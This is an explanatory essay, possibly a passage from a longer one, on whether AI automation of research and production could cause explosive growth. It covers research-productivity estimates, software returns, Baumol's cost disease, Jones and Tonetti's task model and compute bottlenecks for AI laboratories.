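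The difficulty parameter, β, is roughly the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology improves by 1 percent. Technology improved by about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 percent, so β is a little over 3. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.4 in a 2017 working paper and at 3.1 in the published article. They assume researchers never duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1 and r is 1/β, or 0.32 for the published figure.

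In the working paper, they repeated the calculation for narrower fields. The ranges below come from different versions of each calculation:

| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r, if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
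| Wheat, 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Publicly traded US companies, over three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.56 to 1.1 |

Research productivity fell in nearly every case, though for cotton it fell in one version of the calculation and rose in the other. But r is more than 20 times higher for chips than for corn, so a measurement in one field is weak evidence about another. Whether AI research resembles chip design or plant breeding matters more than whether ideas in general get harder to find.

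### Moore's law as evidence for both sides

People on both sides of the debate cite computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat this pace as constant between 1971 and 2014, and find that the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Thorstad uses this figure to argue against Bostrom.

But over the same 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. Each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of chip density, which gives the hardware r of 5. A fully automated loop with returns like these would accelerate rapidly, even though ideas would keep getting harder to find.

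Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, even though β is much lower for chips. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to demand for better chips, which led companies to expand chip research faster than research grew anywhere else. If growth stays at 35 percent a year while the number of researchers doubles, growth per researcher halves. Research productivity can therefore fall rapidly because research effort rises rapidly, even if ideas don't become much harder to find.

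"Harder" may be the wrong word, according to a comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, because the latest doubling adds far more transistors than the first did. Bloom and colleagues partly agree. They define an idea as a proportional improvement for convenience, and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. The choice of words doesn't affect r, which compares doublings of technology with doublings of effort.

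The size of the fall depends on whose research Bloom and colleagues count. Research productivity falls eightfold if they weight each company's spending by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, and 352-fold if they count only Intel and AMD. These figures imply values of r of about 7 and 2.5, respectively. Counting only Intel and AMD is a poor measure of the industry, because Intel did only 0.4 percent of semiconductor research in 1971. Alexey Guzey and colleagues have criticized the Moore's law result for being so sensitive to the choice of input, but r stays well above 1 across this range.

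The assumption about duplicated work matters even less. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, research productivity for chips falls by 5.1 percent a year instead of 6.8. This lowers β to about 0.15, and r is still about 5.

### Did more researchers cause the growth?

The economy-wide figure is less certain than the one for chips. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's research equation to Bloom and colleagues' US data for 1948 to 2014, using a statistical model that allows for random fluctuations. Their best estimates were 5.4 for β and 1.3 for λ, which gives an r of about 0.25. But the standard errors, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimates, were 2.5 for β and 0.8 for λ.

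The uncertainty is so large because TFP and research effort rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. The data would look almost the same whether extra researchers speed up progress a great deal and ideas get harder to find very quickly, or extra researchers help only a little and ideas get harder to find slowly. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data provide only about as much information for separating these two effects as three independent observations would.

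The estimates could not rule out a λ of 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect on growth. If we assume that researchers do contribute, the estimate of r becomes fairly precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.06. But that assumption has to be justified on other grounds.

This makes it hard to treat an economy-wide β of 3 as established, but it doesn't help the case for an explosion. If extra research effort has no effect on growth, automating research won't speed up growth.

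Growth per researcher may also have fallen for other reasons. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might be harder to sell. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention that established companies may be doing more research to defend their market position. Either would reduce growth per researcher without making discoveries harder. An AI company can use a better algorithm in its own laboratory without selling it, so the economy-wide figure could understate the returns to AI research.

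### Estimates for software

The best software data that Erdil and colleagues found come from Stockfish, a frequently updated open-source chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency, meaning how much less computing a new version needs to play as well as an old one. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

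From 255 measurements of efficiency, they estimated that λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48, so r is 0.825. The standard error is 0.15, so the estimate is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. Unlike the TFP data, these measurements provided statistically significant evidence that more research effort led to faster progress. But they caution that developers may have run more tests when the work looked promising, which would distort the result.

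If these values held in a fully automated laboratory, the loop exponent p would be about 0.92. Each doubling of efficiency would take about 6 percent longer than the last, so the first ten doublings together would take about 13 times as long as the first alone. This gradual slowdown would be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth. But the number of tests depends on computing power as well as human work, so the chess estimate may not apply to a laboratory that adds only researchers.

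A simpler way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, which would give an r of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. The shortcut works well only when both grow steadily, and Stockfish improved unevenly, with a large jump in 2020 when developers added a neural network. The r of 5 for chips also comes from this shortcut, though chip density did grow steadily for four decades.

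For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of progress each, an average doubling time. They estimated research effort from the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They then began with a very wide range of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from about 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it with the data:

| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Period | Median r | 90% interval for r |
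|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold at once) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

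All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and the data behind that result are weak. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from the usual doubling time for hardware and another paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They call their conclusions for all four fields tentative.

Even a precise value of r would not determine how fast an explosion would be, because the threshold depends on the ratio of λ to β, while p depends on their difference. At the median r of 1.44 for computer vision, p is about 1.3 if λ is 1 and about 1.09 if λ is 0.3. If the first doubling takes a year, the model reaches infinity after about 5 years in the first case and about 16 in the second. Erdil and colleagues' 90 percent interval for λ in computer vision, 0.29 to 6.0, includes both values of λ.

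### How much the later estimates add

Several later publications also favour values of r around or above 1, but not all of them provide new evidence. Eth and Davidson conclude in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* builds on that paper, and according to it, both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Besiroglu also co-wrote the study of chess and the four other fields.

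Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), uses an r of 1.25 for software and attributes it to Erdil and colleagues, although the figure is not in their tables. The defaults are 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β, with about a tenfold range of uncertainty around β. If that range is centred on the default, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4, so software research alone could produce either a strong acceleration or a marked slowdown in the model.

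Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They put a lot of probability on values above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is at least hard to rule out, but warn that the data on research effort and progress are very imperfect.

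Estimates from 2026 are inconclusive. Chan and colleagues cite central values above 1, whereas Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. Both results can be true because people still do much of the research.

### What the data leave out

Researchers first have to decide whose work counts. For chess programs, they could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow group usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller base, which makes r look lower. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because they didn't know how to add up all the relevant research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

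A more serious problem for AI is that the number of researchers and the computing power available for experiments have grown together. Suppose software efficiency doubled six times while the number of researchers doubled four times. Dividing six by four gives an r of 1.5. But if computing power doubled eight times over the same period and mattered as much as the number of researchers, total research input doubled six times and r was only 1.

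The difference would be even larger in an automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips. If only the number of researchers can grow, and they account for half of the research input, the value to compare with the threshold is 0.5. It would be higher if better software also made experiments need less computing power, or if researchers could easily do without more of it, as the baseline estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* suggests.

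Progress in software is also hard to measure with one number. Erdil and colleagues note that an innovation can reduce the computing a large application needs by a greater percentage than it does for a small one. Some measured progress may therefore have depended on companies running larger and larger applications. A laboratory whose chips stay the same might not get those gains, even if its AI researchers were as good as the human researchers they replaced.

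TFP has a similar problem, because economists cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from estimates of output, labour and capital. For China between 1978 and 2004, one study estimated TFP growth of 3.6 percent a year, while another dataset implies growth close to zero. The disagreement is smaller for the United States, but any error in measured growth carries over into the estimate of r.

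Finally, past returns may not continue. Cancer research, measured by years of life saved per publication, became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then much less productive. A value of r estimated from the first decade would have given a poor forecast for the next two. AI research could also become more productive if a new method opened up easy improvements, or less productive if an old one ran out of them.

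### Falling productivity as an argument against explosive growth

Some critics cite falling research productivity as evidence that AI will not cause explosive economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, does so in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a response to forecasts by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu. The essay predicts an intelligence explosion that accelerates science and technology, but expresses doubt that the world economy could ever sustain growth of 30 percent a year.

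The Foundation for American Innovation argues that Bloom and colleagues' findings seriously undercut such forecasts, because research itself has diminishing returns. However, the outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β, not just on how fast research productivity falls. Productivity fell faster for chips, where r is about 5, than for the US economy, where r is about 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu had already used Bloom and colleagues' low value of r and still found that automated production could make growth explosive.

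The Foundation acknowledges this reply, but expects r to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, barring a major technological breakthrough. It compares AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar, and argues that the migrants' labour is worth little at the margin because the supply is almost unlimited. The comparison is weak, because Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the economy also builds more machines and does more research as it adds workers. Still, nobody has measured how r changes when research effort grows a thousandfold within a few years.

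The Foundation also argues that increasing returns in one business need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more productive as it grows, but people eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with hamburgers. The Foundation cites growth models in which the extra researchers work on new products. Bloom and colleagues tested a central assumption of such models, that research productivity stays constant within each product line, and found that it fell for chips, for most crops and in more than 85 percent of the companies they examined. The Foundation therefore relies both on these findings and on models they contradict.

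The Foundation's best evidence that r will fall comes from the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage. In 130 years of US data, he finds only one change in the yearly gain, around 1930, after electricity had spread through the economy. If TFP keeps rising by fixed amounts while research effort grows exponentially, the ratio of their growth rates falls towards zero. The Foundation expects AI, like electricity, to raise the yearly gain, possibly by a lot, before growth becomes steady again. But AI that can do research, unlike electricity, might keep raising the gain.

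## How hard-to-automate tasks limit economic growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 when they derive their model's 13 percent threshold for explosive growth. Most economists who have estimated comparable elasticities put them below 1. If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people hold back output, however well machines do everything else.

### Baumol's cost disease

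Four musicians take as long to play a string quartet as they did two centuries ago. Their wages have still risen many times over, because musicians could otherwise work in industries where productivity has grown. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

The same mechanism can slow the growth of a whole economy. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom can make one shirt or give one haircut an hour, and people always want equal numbers of both. Fifty people work in each trade, producing 50 shirts and 50 haircuts an hour. Then a new machine makes shirtmakers ten times as productive. Nobody wants 500 shirts with 50 haircuts, so most shirtmakers become hairdressers. With 9 people making shirts and 91 cutting hair, the economy produces about 91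 of each an hour, a rise of 82 percent. If shirts needed no labour, all 100 workers would cut hair, and output would be twice its original level.

If shirtmakers' productivity rises by 10 percent a year, total output initially grows by 5 percent, because half the workers make shirts. After the tenfold improvement, total output grows by only 0.9 percent, because a much smaller share of workers makes shirts. In general, the faster an industry's productivity rises, the less its further gains add to total growth. People still end up with nearly twice as much of everything, so living standards can rise a lot despite the cost disease.

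AI is an extreme case of a product getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Unless people find new uses for AI just as quickly, its share of the economy will shrink as it improves.

### What infinite productivity would be worth

Jones and Tonetti apply this reasoning to tasks. In their model, output requires many tasks, and companies assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. People and machines can fully replace each other within a task, while σ measures how well one task can replace another.

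To see how much the automation of some tasks is worth, divide the list into two groups. The first accounts for a share s of today's costs, and AI multiplies its output by M. The second doesn't change. Total output is then multiplied by

Y = [s·M^(−(1−σ)/σ) + (1−s)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, both outer exponents are −1, and this simplifies to Y = 1/(s/M + 1 − s). Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI made it ten times as productive, Y would be 1/(0.002 + 0.98), a gain of 1.8 percent. If AI made it infinitely productive, the s/M term would disappear, and the gain would be 2.0 percent.

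The same term disappears for every σ below 1, which leaves the formula that Jones and Tonetti derive:

Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

They also apply it to all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they assume accounts for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in those tasks would raise output by 19 percent (they give 18). Doubling productivity in them would provide most of that gain, raising output by 14 percent.

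| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.61 | 3.2% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 3.4-fold |
| 0.9 | 20% | 38-fold |
| 0.99 | 7.4-fold | about 10^17-fold |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The gain from automation therefore depends on how far σ is below 1. If σ is 0.3, automating all cognitive work would raise output by about as much as a decade of ordinary growth. If σ is 0.9, it would transform the economy. A larger s also increases the gain. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports Jones's calculation that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2, but if σ is 0.5, the same change doubles output.

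The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the automated work contribute nothing elsewhere. In the example with shirts and haircuts, the entire gain came from shirtmakers who changed jobs. If everything freed from the automated third were equally useful in the rest of the economy, the other tasks would have 1.5 times their present inputs. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by 78 percent instead of 19. This is an upper limit, since a programmer can't immediately replace an electrician, let alone a factory. Still, 19 percent is a cautious figure even for a low σ. For software alone, the gain would rise from 0.9 percent to 3 percent, which is still small.

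An efficiency explosion in software could be dangerous even if it hardly affected GDP. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the risks arrive sooner, because breaking a single link can do a lot of damage. One of his examples is a criminal who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system.

### How well can one task replace another?

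Nobody has measured σ directly for all the tasks in the economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily companies replace labour with capital. One review of these studies argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Companies can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes labour easier to replace than σ alone implies. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these estimates as upper limits and set σ at 0.3.

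Other models of AI and growth use higher values, between 0.5 and 0.67 according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That paper uses 0.61 for research tasks, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model, but allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. These higher values also come from studies of capital and labour, so they are probably too high if Jones and Tonetti are right that such studies give upper limits. Automating cognitive work produces a gain of 19 percent if the value is 0.3 and 89 percent if it is 0.61.

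As further evidence, Jones and Tonetti cite the share of the economy's income that goes to the owners of computers. That share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

But a σ of 0.3 alone implies a far steeper fall. If people had kept using computers for the same tasks, a thousandfold increase in computing would have cut computing's share of income by a factor of about ten million. The share actually fell by less than a third, so people must have found new uses for computers almost as fast as the old ones got cheaper. The limits on growth depend as much on how quickly machines spread to new tasks as on σ.

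### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti released their study as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026, after several drafts with different numbers. The March draft divides growth in total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Baseline growth comes from people getting better at individual tasks and from everything else that raises productivity across all tasks. The second part is the extra growth from machines doing some of the tasks, since machines improve faster than people.

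To separate the two parts, Jones and Tonetti need to know x, the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As this happens, the same workforce concentrates on fewer tasks, as the former shirtmakers did. In the model, this raises output per worker by x/(1−σ) percent a year. For US business since 1950, they put x at 1.7 percent, so with σ at 0.3 the effect is 2.4 percent a year. The corresponding measure of labour productivity grew by only 2.3 percent a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent.

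Machines improved at individual tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Multiplied by capital's average income share of 35 percent, this accounts for all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in total factor productivity. People have therefore hardly improved at individual tasks, apart from the effects of education, which the official data already exclude. To illustrate this, Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates are at inverting matrices without a computer than graduates were in 1950.

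They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Work done by machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. Historically, the remedy for this problem, known as Baumol's cost disease, has been to give machines more of the work. The effect is smaller in some industries. If automation had stopped in 1987, the computer industry would have lost 20 percent of its growth and car manufacturing 57 percent.

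These results depend heavily on ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to read each industry's history, but decided that OpenAI's Deep Research tool was perfect for the task. They had it list at least a hundred tasks that each industry has always needed and that people could in principle do, and estimate how far companies had automated each one in different decades. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

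| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth (at most) | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people (at least) | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost without new automation (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | no figure |

If ChatGPT overestimated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the guaranteed lead of machines over people nearly disappears. Jones and Tonetti warned in their January draft that using ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in their results and that the numbers might change. The numbers have since changed from that draft, in which the lead was at least 5 points and automation accounted for essentially all TFP growth since 1950.

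A loss of 134 percent means that, without further automation, US productivity would have fallen by 0.9 percent every year for seven decades. It is hard to believe that everything else combined made the economy less productive, so either σ is lower than 0.5 or automation was slower than ChatGPT estimated.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate growth from 2020 onwards. In the simulations, part of output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research. The simulations also assume that ideas get harder to find, with β set to its economy-wide value of 3.

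The first simulation assumes that AI continues the historical pattern, so machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth, compared with 19 percent in the January draft.

In the second, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In slides he presented in May, Jones labels an updated version of this case "Moore's Law Everywhere". Growth in the simulation is already twice its historical rate at the start, in 2020, so the simulation is better read as a test of the mechanism than as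 a forecast.

An index called Φ (the Greek letter phi) explains why the two simulations differ. As with the sum of feedbacks in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth explodes if it is above 1. Jones and Tonetti show that it is approximately

Φ = (yearly improvement of people + x/(1−σ)) / growth of output

They assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year and that output initially grows by 3 percent. When x is 1.7 percent, Φ is (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or slightly below 1. When x is 4 percent, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2.

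The first simulation is therefore close to the threshold. By the same approximation, Φ reaches 1 if σ is 0.32 instead of 0.3, and 1.3 if σ is 0.5. Existing estimates of σ are far too imprecise to show which side of the threshold the economy is on. But this uncertainty makes little difference to forecasts for the next few decades, because growth accelerates very slowly on either side. With the more exact value of 0.95 for Φ, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but it would still be only 2.5 percent in 2075.

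Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links. He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work as an employee of Anthropic. The company approached him after he had finished the article where he gives this view.

### If people always have to do the last 3 percent

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation under each of three assumptions about how far automation can go. In one, people must always do 3 percent of the tasks. Their examples of work that will probably need people for several decades include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Once machines do everything else almost for free, nearly all income goes to workers, and growth falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

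In the second case, every task can eventually be automated, but people always have some tasks left to do. The share of those tasks keeps shrinking toward zero, while capital's share of income stays at around 36 percent. Whether growth explodes depends on Φ.

The third sets the share at −3 percent, which in effect means that machines would become able to do more tasks than the economy has. They would therefore have automated every task by a finite date. After that, machines produce everything, including more machines, and growth explodes.

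In the slower simulation, these three futures look the same for the next 75 years, even though one ends in near-stagnation, one in steady growth and one in infinite output. Growth statistics from the coming decades might therefore be of very little use for predicting which one will happen.

Output can still rise a great deal when a permanent bottleneck keeps it from growing without limit. Suppose that tasks accounting for 95 percent of today's costs become infinitely productive and the other 5 percent never improve. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives a 3.6-fold increase in output. The increase would be 72-fold if all the freed workers and resources were equally useful in the remaining tasks.

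### Looking for early signs

In 2015, the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked what national statistics should show if an economic singularity were approaching. If machines were becoming good substitutes for people, capital's share of income would rise towards 100 percent and productivity growth would speed up. If computing were becoming a good substitute for other inputs, its share of the economy would also rise. He concluded that a singularity was not near, and Trammell and Korinek reached the same conclusion using data up to 2025.

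Jones and Tonetti's figures are mixed. Capital's share of US business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. Nordhaus's test requires this share to rise, but at this pace it would take about another 150 years to reach 100 percent. The share going to computers has fallen.

Neither sign is conclusive. In the middle case of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates for decades while capital's share of income hardly moves, because machines take over new tasks as fast as their old ones get cheap. Someone who watched only that share would miss the acceleration. Official growth figures can also be wrong. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that statistics had understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. It says the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028.

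In May 2024, Daron Acemoglu made the best-known sceptical forecast, that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent in total over the following ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, as Liang (2026) explains in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* ("Who wants to try mass unemployment?"). A saving of about 14 percent on tasks that make up 4.6 percent of the economy gives a gain of 0.66 percent.

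This rule works well for small changes, but the answer depends on how many tasks AI can do profitably within the decade. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. Acemoglu also made his forecast before companies had AI agents that could finish long programming tasks by themselves. It is a useful record of what a careful economist expected from the AI of 2024, but weak evidence of a limit on what later systems can do.

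### What a fixed list of tasks leaves out

The cost shares in the formula describe how people use software and other inputs at today's prices. If programming became free, companies would presumably redesign their products and make things that are too expensive to develop now. The history of computing suggests that such new uses can matter a lot.

Jones and Tonetti's list contains only tasks that have always existed, such as tilling soil. A satellite-guided tractor counts as a new way to do an old task. They also tried a version of the model in which people invent new products that require new tasks, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. They add that new tasks would not necessarily help in a world of weak links, since each new task can also hold up production.

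Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises several other objections, including that research in the model improves machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies would concentrate on the bottlenecks. Jones's own reasoning supports this, since he notes in his slides that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns. But companies have had this incentive since 1950, and the historical rate of about 2 percent a year already includes its effects. AI would change the result only if it made such research easier, not just more profitable.

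Coey also thinks AI could change the research equation. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, ideas might not get harder to find as quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's model, Φ is proportional to the returns to research, λ/β. If AI lowered β from 3 to 1.5, Φ would double, and the slower simulation would become explosive. Coey's evidence for such a change is early and anecdotal.

Another suggestion is to add "digital workers", whose number grows with investment. They would relieve the shortage of human labour only in tasks they can do, so adding them amounts to assuming that the remaining bottlenecks are mostly work that AI is good at.

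The model also leaves out the help that machines could give people with tasks that people still do. If AI tools made nurses and electricians 3 percent more productive every year, instead of the assumed 0.5 percent, growth in income per person would rise by 2.5 percentage points without any further automation. Coey thinks such help may be closer to how people use AI in at least some tasks.

### The race between automation and bottlenecks

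Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that growth can still explode with σ below 1 if automation advances fast enough. Their results are closer to Jones and Tonetti's than the contrast drawn in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) suggests, since Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation also ends in an explosion.

The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how fast is fast enough. As long as capital's share of income stays steady, automation adds about x/(1−σ) to yearly growth in income per person. The table assumes that people still do 19 percent of the tasks at the start, as they did in 2023 by ChatGPT's estimate:

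| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year (x) | Human share of tasks after ten years | Growth from automation if σ = 0.3 | Growth from automation if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.6% | 2.9% a year | 4% a year |
| 4% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 8% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 14% | 20% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 29% | 40% |

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is constant, even if that fraction is 20 percent. For growth to keep accelerating, the fraction has to rise every year, or machines have to automate every task. Feedback from automated research could make the fraction rise, as it does in the simulations. The accumulation of data could also do so in the model from *Data-Driven Automation*, where machines improve as quickly at the next task to be automated as at the ones they already do. Automation then outpaces the cost disease and approaches 100 percent,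 even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

Forecasters disagree mainly about x. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they think that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. With σ at 0.3, their baseline would require machines to take over roughly 2 to 3 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, only slightly faster than in the past.

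Bayesian Investor, a blogger who attended a talk by Jones, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The blogger's forecast would require x to reach about 20 percent a year, roughly five times the rate in the computer industry. The blogger argues that AI systems have become general learners, whose skills carry over from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 are too old to show this. The blogger also expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and AI to outperform people at every task on Jones and Tonetti's list that economic growth requires.

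Jones's formula suggests that the slow growth he predicts depends more on the rate of automation than on his low σ (0.2 in the later version), though the blogger attributes it almost entirely to σ. At the historical automation rate of 2 percent, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases growth from 2.5 to 4 percent a year. Keeping σ at 0.2 and raising the automation rate to 20 percent increases growth to 25 percent. The blogger argues more convincingly that σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck, and full automation also leads to an explosion in Jones's model.

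The main dispute is therefore about when full automation will arrive, and the best evidence will probably come from physical work. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless cars completed a 2005 desert race organized by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The blogger replies that progress in robotics now depends on ordinary hardware engineering and training data, and no longer on new ideas. If that is right, robots should become able in the next few years to learn unfamiliar jobs without years of separate development for each one.

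## Whether computing power and experiments limit AI research

The bottlenecks that slow an economy can also slow an AI laboratory. Thorstad gives a computing example that he credits to Aghion and colleagues. If an algorithm takes 100 minutes to run, and programmers can speed up 90 minutes of that work without limit but cannot speed up the rest, it will still take at least ten minutes, so it can become at most ten times faster.

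The nine-tenths has to refer to running time, not the number of steps. If nine steps out of ten account for only half the time, making them instant merely doubles the speed. The limit depends heavily on how much of the work stays slow:

| Share of the time that can be sped up | Overall speed-up if that part runs 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
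| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

As Thorstad argues, one such bottleneck would slow self-improvement. But even if the speedup were limited to tenfold, a laboratory at that limit would make a decade's progress in a year. The limit also rises if AI learns to do part of the slow tenth of the work.

In 2025, Benjamin Jones, who also worked on Aghion and colleagues' growth models, published a model of AI in research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the point that computing power for AI researchers becomes less valuable if it grows much faster than human labour. Suppose people and AI each do half the work of a project. Making the AI's half ten times faster makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast, but making it ten times faster again adds only 9 percent.

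More capable AI can ease the shortage of human labor by taking over some of the research tasks people do. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better AI does more work per chip and also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. But the paper deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which could remain even after AI had taken over all the human tasks.

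### Why more researchers may need more chips

AI research is largely experimental. Researchers usually can't tell from a description whether a new training method works, so they train one model with it and one without it and compare the results. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the most promising ideas also need expensive tests on large models. All of these experiments use chips that a company could instead use to train its next product or run AI systems that do research.

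Whitfill and Wu add experiments to the research equation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. In their version, progress depends on research input, F, which combines labour, L, with computing power for experiments, K:

dA/dt = θA^(1−β) F^λ

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here θ is a constant, γ is the weight on computing power, and σ measures how easily labour and computing power replace each other. Doubling both of them doubles F. Suppose that AI systems can now do everything human researchers do, while the number of chips stays fixed. As software gets more efficient, L grows but K doesn't. What happens next depends on σ:

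- If σ is below 1, F approaches a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can keep accelerating only if β is below 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.
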